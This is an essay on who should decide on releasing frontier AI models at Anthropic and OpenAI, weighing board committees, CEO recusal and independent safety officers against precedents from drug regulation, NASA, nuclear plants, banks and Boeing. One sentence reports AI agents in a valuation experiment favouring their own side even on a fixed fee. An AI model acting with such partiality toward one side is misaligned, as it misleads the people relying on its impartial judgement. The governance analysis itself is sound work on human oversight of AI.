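Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Liddell was also chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. Both have experience of running large organisations, and Narasimhan, as a drug company's chief executive, is used to waiting for safety approval. Neither made his career in AI research, so they would need some technical help from people outside management.

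Sharma reports from the share-sale filing that the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on a model's risks. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had seen no explicit mandate for the company to defer to the board on such questions. The committee can presumably ask difficult questions and take its concerns to the other directors, but Anthropic has not published a rule requiring the committee to approve a model before release.

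Anthropic could turn it into a proper special committee without redesigning the company. It would need to add a third member, provide a budget, and amend the policy to require the committee's written consent for listed decisions and remove the chief executive from the final decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer could still prepare the assessment and recommend an answer.

### The case for keeping the chief executive in

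The chief executive may understand the technology better than anyone on the committee. At Anthropic, Amodei may also be more worried about AI than the average director, and if so, recusing him could make a release more likely. This is a serious objection to removing the chief executive from the decision altogether, but a much weaker one to a rule that lets the chief executive give evidence and block a release alone. Under that rule, a cautious chief executive loses only the power to approve a release that the committee would refuse.

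Another objection is that a release committee would slow the company down. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports an argument by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, that having to persuade Anthropic's trust or the directors it appoints can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. A release committee would also cause some delay, and the delays that Kolter described do hurt OpenAI. Much of the delay comes from involving directors late. If the committee follows the tests from March, it can decide within a few days of the final results, and the company can set it a binding deadline in advance. Missing the deadline should not count as approval. Security fixes and other changes that only reduce risk can go ahead without waiting for the committee.

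A chief executive is also one identifiable person to hold responsible, whereas committee members can blame each other, though this will be harder if each of them signs a written decision. The chief executive remains responsible for building the safeguards and giving the committee complete information, but no longer has sole responsibility for a judgement that outsiders have good reason to doubt. An honest chief executive may welcome that change.

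### How recusal fails

The directors who decide in the chief executive's place may owe their seats to the chief executive. Fried argues that Altman selected OpenAI's current board. Its directors will remember that most of those who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days. Under Delaware's amended section 144, an interested person's role in nominating or electing a director is not by itself evidence that the director lacks independence. That standard may be fair in a lawsuit, but a company can apply a stricter one when it chooses a safety committee. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the Anthropic board's committee for nominations and governance. Such committees commonly propose board candidates, but she should have no part in choosing who reviews her brother's releases.

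Commercial ties can have the same effect. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the board of the company they are meant to control. The other nine have the double loyalty that caused trouble in *Weinberger*, although the restriction to the mission gives them the same instructions on safety in both roles.

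Even a disinterested committee can make bad decisions if the chief executive controls what it hears. Gioino reports that former OpenAI directors testified in the Musk case that Altman had misled them. Staff can correct a misleading account only if they feel safe doing so. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their account of a disputed event, and they deny wrongdoing. But a committee should take the warning seriously whoever was right about the dismissals, because frightened staff will stay silent even if they have a formal right to speak to directors. A committee that hears only from senior managers, and never sees results that contradict the recommendation, should suspect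 that someone is filtering the results.

Recusals can leave too few directors to act. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that six of Anthropic's seven board seats were filled in early October 2026. If the two Amodeis and the director elected by investors all withdrew from a decision, three directors would remain. The usual quorum is a majority of all seats, in this case four, so the board could not act. It can avoid this by delegating the decision in advance to a standing committee with its own quorum. Otherwise, directors may be tempted to decide just before the vote that a colleague's interest is too small to matter.

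A casting vote can also return the decision to the chief executive who was supposed to give it up. According to loops, the charter that Anthropic used before its listing let the chief executive break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest in it. With six directors, a 3–3 split was possible. The exception would have helped only if his shareholding counted as a conflict, and under Delaware's definitions it might not have. A recusal rule should state that the chief executive's shares count as a conflict and that the model is held back while the vote is tied.

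## Giving the decision to a safety officer

A company could give threshold decisions to a safety officer, a named employee with formal authority to make them, and keep the board committee for disputes. The committee meets only occasionally, while the officer is there when staff run the tests and can ask about a strange result the same day. But the officer works in a company the chief executive runs, so much depends on what happens when the two disagree.

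A safety officer can also have a financial interest in the decision. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it named Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan brings expertise to the decision, but like the chief executive, he is a founder with shares in the company.

### Sole authority, joint signature or veto

A company can divide the authority in three main ways. In each, the chief executive alone should still be able to hold a model back, as under the recusal rule.

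| Design | What a release needs | If the officer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sole authority | The officer's approval | The company holds the model back, and nobody can overrule the officer |
| Joint signature | Approval from both the officer and the chief executive | The company holds the model back until the officer agrees |
| Veto | The chief executive's approval, with no objection from the officer | The chief executive gives up or asks the board to lift the veto |

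Giving a safety officer sole authority over a decision stops the chief executive's shares from influencing it, but leaves nobody to correct the officer. An officer who will be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a successful launch has a reason to refuse approval too often. A chief executive who can't appeal against those refusals may look for a more agreeable officer.

When the chief executive and the safety officer must both sign a decision, the officer is more likely to give way in a long deadlock, because the chief executive can usually affect the officer's career and the officer can't do much to the chief executive's. The effect of a disagreement also depends on how the rule is worded. If both must sign a release, disagreement holds the model back. But if both must agree that a model has crossed a danger threshold, work continues when they disagree, because there is no finding.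 Anthropic's rule for joint approval doesn't settle which of these would happen. A joint rule should treat a model as over the threshold until both people have signed a statement that it isn't.

An officer with a veto doesn't have to persuade the chief executive, because an objection sends the dispute to the board. The special committee should hear it, since the chief executive may have a vote on the full board. The drawback is that using a veto takes courage, so an officer may save objections for the worst cases and consent to the rest by staying silent.

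The best arrangement probably combines the last two. The officer must approve every release in writing, and only the special committee can override a refusal, giving its reasons on the record. If the post is empty, no release can go ahead until it is filled. Companies do leave such posts empty. According to Banking Dive, Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022.

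The officer should also see commercial promises before the company makes them. Under Anthropic's policy, the officer checks that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. This could stop a sales team from promising a customer a model that hasn't yet passed its tests. Such a promise would make it much more expensive for the company to refuse to release the model later.

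### Certifying a batch of medicine

European medicine law comes close to giving one person sole authority over releases. Under the EU's 2001 directive on medicines, a manufacturer must always have at least one "qualified person" available, usually someone with a four-year degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years' practical experience. The company can't release a batch for sale until this person has certified it in a register. National authorities can suspend a qualified person who neglects these duties.

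The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives detailed guidance on the qualified person's job. According to GMP Publishing's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the qualified person certifies that each batch complies with national law, the product's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice. The marketing authorisation is the regulator's permission to sell the medicine, and it includes a specification for the finished product. If a tablet must contain between 95 and 105 milligrams of a drug and the laboratory finds 91, the qualified person refuses to certify the batch. A manager could ask a second qualified person to certify it, but that person would have to apply the same specification and would face the same risk of suspension.

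No one can check a whole factory alone. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* explains that the qualified person must carry out a few duties personally but can delegate work on 21 others and rely on the company's quality systems, with "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". If something unexpected goes wrong in production, the qualified person can still certify the batch after an investigation, provided that the product and its ingredients meet their registered specifications. The regulator approved those specifications before the batch was made, so they limit the qualified person's judgement.

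### NASA and the nuclear industry

NASA has to make safety decisions with much less certainty. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts, after insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule and budget and could also waive its own technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority responsible for those requirements and for every waiver. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

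NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and for health, funded from outside the programmes they check. A programme manager needs their formal agreement to accept a significant safety risk. If the authorities refuse, either side can appeal up through the agency, ultimately to its administrator. This arrangement is close to a veto that only the board can lift.

The arrangement had a public test in June 2006, when NASA reviewed whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still break off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. Neither official appealed further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July, which doesn't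 show that Griffin was right about the odds. But the public knew who had objected, why, and who had overruled them. Griffin faced schedule pressure, but he didn't hold shares in the organization he ran, as many chief executives do.

When a decision puts people such as astronauts at risk, NASA's rules also require consent from them or from someone who speaks for them. The public can't opt out of the risk once an AI company has released a dangerous model, and at most AI companies nobody has the job of consenting or refusing on the public's behalf.

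US nuclear rules protect the independence of all quality-assurance staff rather than a single official. Appendix B to the federal licensing rules for nuclear plants requires these staff to have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and check that the company has carried them out. They must report to a level of management high enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The rule doesn't give any of them the final say in a dispute with the plant's managers, but they have the backing of a federal regulator that can shut the plant.

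Even so, formal independence does not always prevent bad decisions. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had been subject to the quality-assurance rules throughout. The operator's own investigation blamed management for focusing on production and doing only the minimum that regulation required.

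### What happened at banks with risk officers

Banks offer the best statistical evidence, because many have appointed chief risk officers and their losses are public. These officers oversee risk across the whole bank. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, requires the largest banks to have one who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer can therefore take concerns to the committee without going through the chief executive, but has no general right to veto a trade.

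Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US banking groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank on six measures. Four concerned the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met. They measured extreme losses as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year.

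Banks whose risk functions scored higher in 2005 and 2006 did better in the financial crisis. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.64% smaller extreme losses in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, it was associated with extreme losses between 5.4% and 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. An average bank's shares fell 4.7% on its worst days, so a reduction of that size means a fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% instead, which is a small but useful difference.

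The cause is also hard to establish. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a better job, so the officer's standing may reflect the bank's caution more than create it. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and ran other tests, and concluded that changing attitudes to risk couldn't explain the whole result. But they thought both explanations were important in practice and very difficult to separate. They also found that banks hit hard by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the years that followed. These banks did not strengthen them more than other banks did, so a bad experience apparently wasn't enough to make a careless bank appoint a powerful officer.

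*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. It found that banks with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, but no more use of safer, traditional ones. Pernell told the University of Toronto that risk managers had lost influence in the boom of the 1990s and won it back by promising to increase profits. Many became chief risk officers believing that their job was to get the best return for a given risk. Other managers may also have become less careful about risk once somebody else was in charge of it, an effect known as moral licensing.

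Both mechanisms could easily appear in an AI company. A safety officer who takes pride in finding a way to launch every model does useful work but is the wrong person to decide whether a model should launch. And a research team may look less hard for a dangerous ability if it assumes the officer will catch it. To address the second problem, the company could have the head of each testing team sign for that team's results, as well as the officer. The bank findings don't show that either outcome is inevitable. Pernell pointed out that many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis and had far less trouble with derivatives.

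These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one mainly measured the risk officer's standing and the other measured whether a bank had appointed one. The Dodd-Frank Act allowed a cleaner test of appointment, because it forced some banks to create a risk committee or appoint a risk officer. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues) compared these banks with banks that already had such committees or officers. It also compared banks just above and just below the size at which the law required a committee.

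CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) reports no sign that the Dodd-Frank requirement reduced risk. Of 120 statistical tests, 3% showed significantly lower risk, 14% showed significantly higher risk, and 83% showed no significant change. The tests overlap, so they aren't 120 separate pieces of evidence. An earlier draft, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), suggested that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having the officer or the committee.

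*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* found that banks forced by law to create a risk committee didn't become less risky, while banks that chose to create one had lower risk, especially if its members had more expertise. The banks that chose to have a committee mainly reduced their extreme losses, and their share prices were more volatile from day to day. They may have given their committees real work, or they may have been better run to begin with.

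A law that only requires every AI company to appoint a safety officer would therefore probably achieve little. But none of these studies tested an officer with a right of refusal, so they are weak evidence against granting that right. They also measured losses to a bank and its shareholders, which executives already have some reason to avoid. An AI company's shareholders would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous release.

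### How Boeing's certifiers failed

Boeing's 737 MAX suggests that safety officers may not be independent even when they have a right of refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has long authorised manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough staff to do it all itself. It used to appoint these people individually, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own certifiers, and the FAA supervised the unit as a whole. The certifiers had the government's authority to refuse to approve a design, but Boeing managers decided their pay and career prospects.

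The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing's certifiers were responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans by November 2016.

Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. In the version Boeing put into service, a false reading from a single sensor could trigger it.

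An investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, which reported in September 2020, found several occasions when the certifiers could have intervened. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four employees with FAA authority knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling the software a new function would lead to more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. One of the certifiers agreed. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't understand the change.

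Boeing had evidence of the pressure on these employees. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the certifiers who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled the government's own engineers in Boeing's favour. The software later played a central part in both crashes that led to the lawsuit against Boeing's directors.

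Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new certifier individually and assign its own advisers to stay in contact with certifiers. Supervisors at companies that make large airliners can face civil penalties for interfering with certifiers' work, for example by threatening them or giving them conflicting duties. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a command from the pilot.

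The law helped, but didn't make the certifiers fully independent. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom to lay off first. The strength of a safety officer's right of refusal therefore depends on the rules on the officer's pay and removal.

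### Refusing a model without a specification

An AI safety officer has a harder job than a qualified person, even with the same formal power. The qualified person compares a batch with limits that a regulator has approved. By contrast, Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It also accepts that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

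Suppose a company will release a model only if its safeguards stop at least 48 of 50 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The safeguards stop 46, and the safety officer refuses to approve the release. The chief executive argues that two of the four successful testers used confidential information that no real attacker would have, so the result should count as 48. The officer replies that a real attacker would have more than 50 attempts. Both arguments are reasonable, so the company still needs someone to judge whether the model meets the threshold. Most threshold decisions are vaguer, because they combine many tests with guesses about how people will use the model.

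An officer who cannot point to a broken rule has less power. The officer has to defend a personal judgement, perhaps against a chief executive who is a better-known scientist and has $750 million at stake. Colleagues may see a refusal to approve a model as timidity. If the company replaces the officer, the successor can approve the same model in good faith, which would be much harder with a batch of medicine that had failed its specification. An officer who gives in to the chief executive is also hard to hold to account.

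The company can partly make up for the missing specification by writing one for each model. In March, before anyone knows the results, the officer should record which tests the company will run, which results would block a June release, and which excuses for a bad result it will accept. In the example, the officer would have to decide beforehand whether attempts using confidential information count. The chief executive can comment on this document but shouldn't approve it. Anyone who wants to change it after the results arrive has to persuade the special committee.

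The company also needs to have the burden of showing that a model is safe enough to release, because uncertainty favours the launch if the officer has to prove that the model is dangerous. With the burden on the company, the officer can refuse because the evidence is incomplete, without having to predict a disaster. This rule will sometimes hold back a harmless model, but the special committee can correct an officer who demands impossible proof. That is a good reason to give the officer a veto that the committee can lift, rather than sole authority.

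A written test plan can't cover a danger that nobody expected. Boeing's certifiers had thousands of pages of rules and still relied on a crucial, mistaken assumption about how fast a pilot would react. An officer who finds something alarming that the plan doesn't cover should be able to stop the release for that reason alone, and should explain the decision to the committee within a few days.

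## Paying and protecting a safety officer

A safety officer will find it easier to refuse a release if they don't risk their savings or job by doing so. AI companies usually pay employees partly in shares, so most of their staff have both at stake, and no employee of such a company is completely disinterested in a major release. But the company can greatly reduce the pressure on a safety officer by removing most of their financial interest and making them hard to dismiss.

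### What ties an officer to the company

A hypothetical safety officer owns $8 million of the company's shares and is due to receive another $6 million over the next four years. If a refusal cuts the share price by 5%, the officer loses $700,000 on the combined $14 million. An officer who leaves keeps the $8 million but forfeits any shares that haven't vested. Unvested shares therefore give the officer a reason to please whoever controls the officer's job, as well as to worry about the share price.

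A bonus is usually worth less than shares, but someone has to decide each year whether the officer has earned it. If the chief executive decides, the officer's bonus depends on the person whose work the officer is checking. An officer with neither shares nor a bonus still needs the salary, and will probably want another job afterwards. An officer who wants to run a product team has a reason to be accommodating, while one who wants to join a regulator or a rival may gain by being strict.

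A safety officer's loyalty to colleagues is the hardest conflict of interest to reduce. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to Lichtenberg, so a 5% fall from the listing price would cost them about $7 billion. Other employees own far less, but a fall could affect whether they can buy a house. Even an officer who owns no shares works with these people every day, and pay rules can't remove that pressure. In the company-valuation experiment, even agents paid a fixed fee favoured their own side.

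### Who holds the post now

At Anthropic, Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The policy in force since July 2026 doesn't name the current officer. If it is still Kaplan, the officer has a slightly larger stake than the chief executive. Lichtenberg lists 242,351,170 shares for Kaplan, about 1.7 million more than for Amodei. Kaplan's shares were worth about $20.1 billion at the listing price. The total includes some options, and share units worth about $53 million that were due to vest within 60 days. A ban on new awards would therefore leave nearly all of Kaplan's financial interest in place.

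Anthropic's policy does not mention the officer's pay, shares, term of office or dismissal, but it lets staff send complaints about the officer to a board member. In most companies, management can remove an employee unless the board has reserved that decision. Kaplan would be unusually hard to remove, because he belongs to the founders' company, which, according to Anthropic's share-sale filing, casts 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. His position as a founder gives him both this security and the conflict of interest, and a successor from outside the founding group might have much less of each.

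Anthropic sets a stricter standard for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The reviewers, and everyone above them in their own organisation, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Kaplan would fail this test because of his shares. An employee who owned no shares but reported to Amodei would also fail, because Amodei owns shares.

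OpenAI has no public equivalent with the same authority. Its closest post has been the head of preparedness, who leads work on severe risks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI* puts the pay at about $555,000 a year plus equity and says the holder would help guide launch decisions. According to the same outlet's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, Dylan Scandinaro, formerly of Anthropic, got the job. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness* reports that OpenAI moved an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning less than a year after announcing the preparedness team.

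Scandinaro's current role is unclear. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. The company replied that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The public doesn't know how much OpenAI equity Jain or Scandinaro holds, when it vests, or who can dismiss them.

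### How banks pay the people who check them

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, dealt with a similar problem after the 2008 crisis. Its 2009 principles on pay require banks to pay risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. A risk manager who reviews a trading desk, for example, should not get a bigger bonus because the desk had a profitable year. Under standards issued later that year, banks should also pay these staff enough to attract experienced people and judge them mainly on the objectives of their own function.

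This rule might achieve very little if an AI company copied it word for word. A large bank has dozens of businesses, so a risk manager with shares in the whole group gains only slightly from one desk's profits. An AI company may earn most of its revenue from a handful of models, so a safety officer with shares could gain a great deal from every launch, even if their pay had no link to any product team's bonus. The European Banking Authority's guidelines for control staff are a better model. They call for mostly fixed pay, with no variable part that depends on the results of business decisions the staff took part in, such as approving a new product. For a safety officer, that would rule out nearly all share awards.

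According to the Board's progress reports, nearly all its member countries had turned the 2009 principles into rules or guidance for banks by the mid-2010s. It is harder to tell whether banks' risk staff became independent. At Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened large numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that the risk officer for the branch business had answered mainly to the head of that business, who was responsible for the targets. Even when a bank calculates a risk officer's bonus correctly, the officer's career may still depend on the executive whose business they check.

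Few studies isolate the effect of how control staff are paid. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson found in 2008 that US companies that later had to correct their accounts were more likely to have given their audit committee directors stock options. That fits the worry about paying overseers in equity, although companies with weak accounting may differ from others in many ways.

A 2015 study by Tobias Berg offers better evidence that insiders can be useful checks. Berg examined about 75,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank from 2008 to 2011. Applications above a certain level of risk needed approval from risk managers as well as loan officers. The bank changed that level during the period, so Berg could compare similar loans with and without the extra check. The risk managers' involvement cut default rates by more than half, even though the bank employed them. The study doesn't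 separate the effect of their pay from the effect of a second opinion. A safety officer will also get much less feedback than a mortgage risk manager, who can see within a few years which loans went bad.

### Cash instead of shares

The simplest reform is to pay the officer only in cash. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported. A hypothetical officer might therefore be offered the advertised $555,000 salary plus $6 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years. Paid entirely in cash, the same package would come to $2,055,000 a year. The figures in the table hold if any change in the share price comes soon after the award and lasts, and if the officer keeps the shares for the four years.

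| | Salary and shares | Cash only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-year total, share price unchanged | $8.22 million | $8.22 million |
| Four-year total, share price doubles | $14.22 million | $8.22 million |
| Four-year total, share price halves | $5.22 million | $8.22 million |
| Cost to the officer of a 5% fall soon after the award | $300,000 | Nothing |

A candidate who thinks the share price is equally likely to double or halve would want more than $2,055,000. The shares are worth $7.5 million to that candidate on average, so the matching cash salary is about $2.43 million. Either salary is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. Recruitment is the bigger problem, because people who expect the share price to rise tenfold will turn the job down, and they may include many of the researchers who know the models best. Candidates who accept cash may doubt the company's prospects,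 but that is not much of a drawback in a safety officer.

Removing the safety officer's shares without raising the salary would also be a mistake. Ellul and Yerramilli treated a bank risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's as one sign of the officer's standing. If the safety officer earns a quarter of what senior researchers earn, colleagues may conclude that the job doesn't matter, and ambitious people will avoid it.

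### Old shares and later awards

Cash pay doesn't help much if the officer already has a large stake in the company. An internal candidate should sell their shares when appointed and exchange any unvested shares for cash. The company should set the sale timetable before the officer sees any confidential test results, since trading on them would be illegal.

A safety officer at a newly listed company may find it difficult to sell their shares, because such companies usually stop staff from selling for some months. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). An employee with $8 million in shares could therefore have sold $800,000 worth that day, leaving $7.2 million at stake. The company and its banks can waive such restrictions, and they should do so for a safety officer.

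Selling would cost a founder far more. A Californian whose shares cost almost nothing would owe more than a third of the proceeds in tax. US government officials who must sell investments under ethics rules can postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into approved assets, but company employees cannot. It would be unrealistic to ask Kaplan to pay perhaps $7 billion in tax to keep a job he could hand to someone else. Anthropic would do better to appoint an officer who isn't a founder and keep Kaplan as an adviser.

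The ban on awards should last beyond the officer's term, because a chief executive could otherwise hint at a generous pay package in another department afterwards. Two years would cover most such promises. The same rule should apply to shares in competitors, since an officer who moves from one developer to another may still hold shares in the former employer that gain value when the new one delays a model.

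### A fixed term and protection from dismissal

An officer with no shares can still lose the job. In 2004 HBOS, a British bank that nearly collapsed four years later, dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore. Moore told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the bank it was growing too fast, and that his replacement was a sales manager with no experience in risk management. HBOS said he had lost his post in a reorganisation, and an inquiry it commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG rejected his claims. A company can nearly always find another reason to remove an awkward employee, so the protection has to cover who decides on a dismissal as well as the grounds for it.

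US rules for investment funds provide a good template. A fund must have a chief compliance officer, who often works for the firm that manages the fund. The fund's board must approve the officer's appointment and pay, and only the board can remove the officer. Each of these decisions needs a majority of the directors who are independent of the management firm. The rules also forbid the firm's staff from coercing or misleading the officer. EU law gives a bank's head of risk similar but weaker protection. The bank cannot remove them without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role.

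An AI company could let only its special committee dismiss the officer, and only for misconduct, incapacity or serious neglect of the job. Disagreement over a release should not be grounds for dismissal. If the company removes the officer for any reason not on that list, it should pay the salary for the rest of the term. On the figures above, an officer removed this way one year into a five-year term would receive about $8.2 million. The committee should also have to approve any pay cut, transfer or reduction in the officer's staff, because a chief executive who can't dismiss the officer could still take away the people who run the tests.

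Anthropic could also give the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to dismiss the officer. The share-sale filing describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", which would make them a better choice than a board that includes two founders. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Their shares would fall in value after a refusal, so the officer would have the least protection when it was most needed.

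The officer's term should probably last about five years and not be renewable. If the company can renew it, the officer spends the last year hoping for reappointment. But a single term has drawbacks: the officer leaves just as they have become good at the job, and may struggle to return to research after five years away. Some officers will want to join a competitor, and most agreements not to do so are unenforceable in California. The company could keep the officer on salary for another year to train a successor, which would at least put a year between their last release decision and their next job.

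### Borrowing an officer from outside

A university, nonprofit evaluator or government agency could lend the company a safety officer for two or three years. The officer would remain employed by the lender, keep their pension and have a guaranteed job to return to. This would weaken several of the officer's ties to the company, including some of their loyalty to colleagues there, because their career and most of their friends would be elsewhere.

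Outsiders know less about the company and may need months to learn which results to distrust and which engineer to ask about them. Several new models may appear in that time. The company may also hesitate to show its most sensitive research to someone who will leave in two years. There is some precedent for overcoming that reluctance. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators assess the company's models and practices but do not approve releases.

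The lending organisation must also be independent of the AI company. If it earns half its income from the company, it may press the officer to accommodate the company. It should pay the officer itself, from a fee the company commits to for the full term, so that the fee doesn't depend on the officer's decisions.

### Can an insider be independent enough?

Critics can argue that none of these protections removes the main conflict of interest. An officer who has sold every share still depends on the company for a salary, has chosen to work there, and probably believes that the world is better off with the company in the lead. If a delay threatened the company's survival, the officer's job would be at risk too. Anthropic appears to accept part of this argument, since its rules for outside reviewers would exclude its own staff.

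However, many institutions rely on people who are not perfectly detached. US federal judges regularly rule against the government that pays them. They can do so without being indifferent to their country because they have life tenure and Congress may not cut their salaries. Insiders also see things that a detached outsider would miss, such as a test that a team quietly dropped. Removing $20 billion in shares from the decision would be a large improvement even if the officer still liked their colleagues.

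The critics are right that a safety officer employed by the company is not strictly disinterested. But the defenders are right about most of the officer's daily work, because a well-protected employee will usually give the same answer as an outsider when a result is clear. The officer's remaining loyalty matters in close cases, such as Anthropic's finding on automated research. A company should therefore not describe its officer as disinterested, and should send close calls to people outside management even when the officer and the chief executive agree. The officer could mark a decision as close before learning the chief executive's view.

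### An officer with nothing to lose from delay

Removing a safety officer's shares may make the officer too cautious. Fear of blame already gives the officer a reason to refuse to approve a model, even when it would help millions of people at little risk. An officer with shares would at least bear some of the loss from a delay.

Drug regulators have long faced the complaint that they are too cautious. A harmful drug that they approve makes headlines, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom learn that it existed. In 1992 Congress responded to slow reviews with a law that led to deadlines for the US drug regulator. But hurrying a cautious reviewer can also do harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later.

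Giving the officer shares would be a poor way to make them consider the harm of a delay, because they would then care about lost profit, which is a bad measure of what the public loses. If a model's main benefit is free medical advice for people who can't afford a doctor, the share price may hardly reflect that benefit. The chief executive, the sales staff and the investors already have strong reasons to point out the downsides of waiting, so the company is unlikely to overlook them just because the officer has no shares.

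It makes more sense to require the officer to include in each refusal an estimate of what users will lose from the delay, the evidence that would change the officer's mind, and a date for looking at the model again. The special committee should also compare the officer's written predictions with what happens after each release. An officer who repeatedly predicts that criminals will defeat a safeguard within a week, when it holds for months, is probably too strict.

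## Trusts and foundations that choose the board

A board committee that can refuse a release, or a safety officer whom only that committee can dismiss, is only as independent as the directors on the committee. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace any who delay too many products. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of its directors, and OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation choose its directors.

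### The trustees

The trust has five seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees serving in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October. The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

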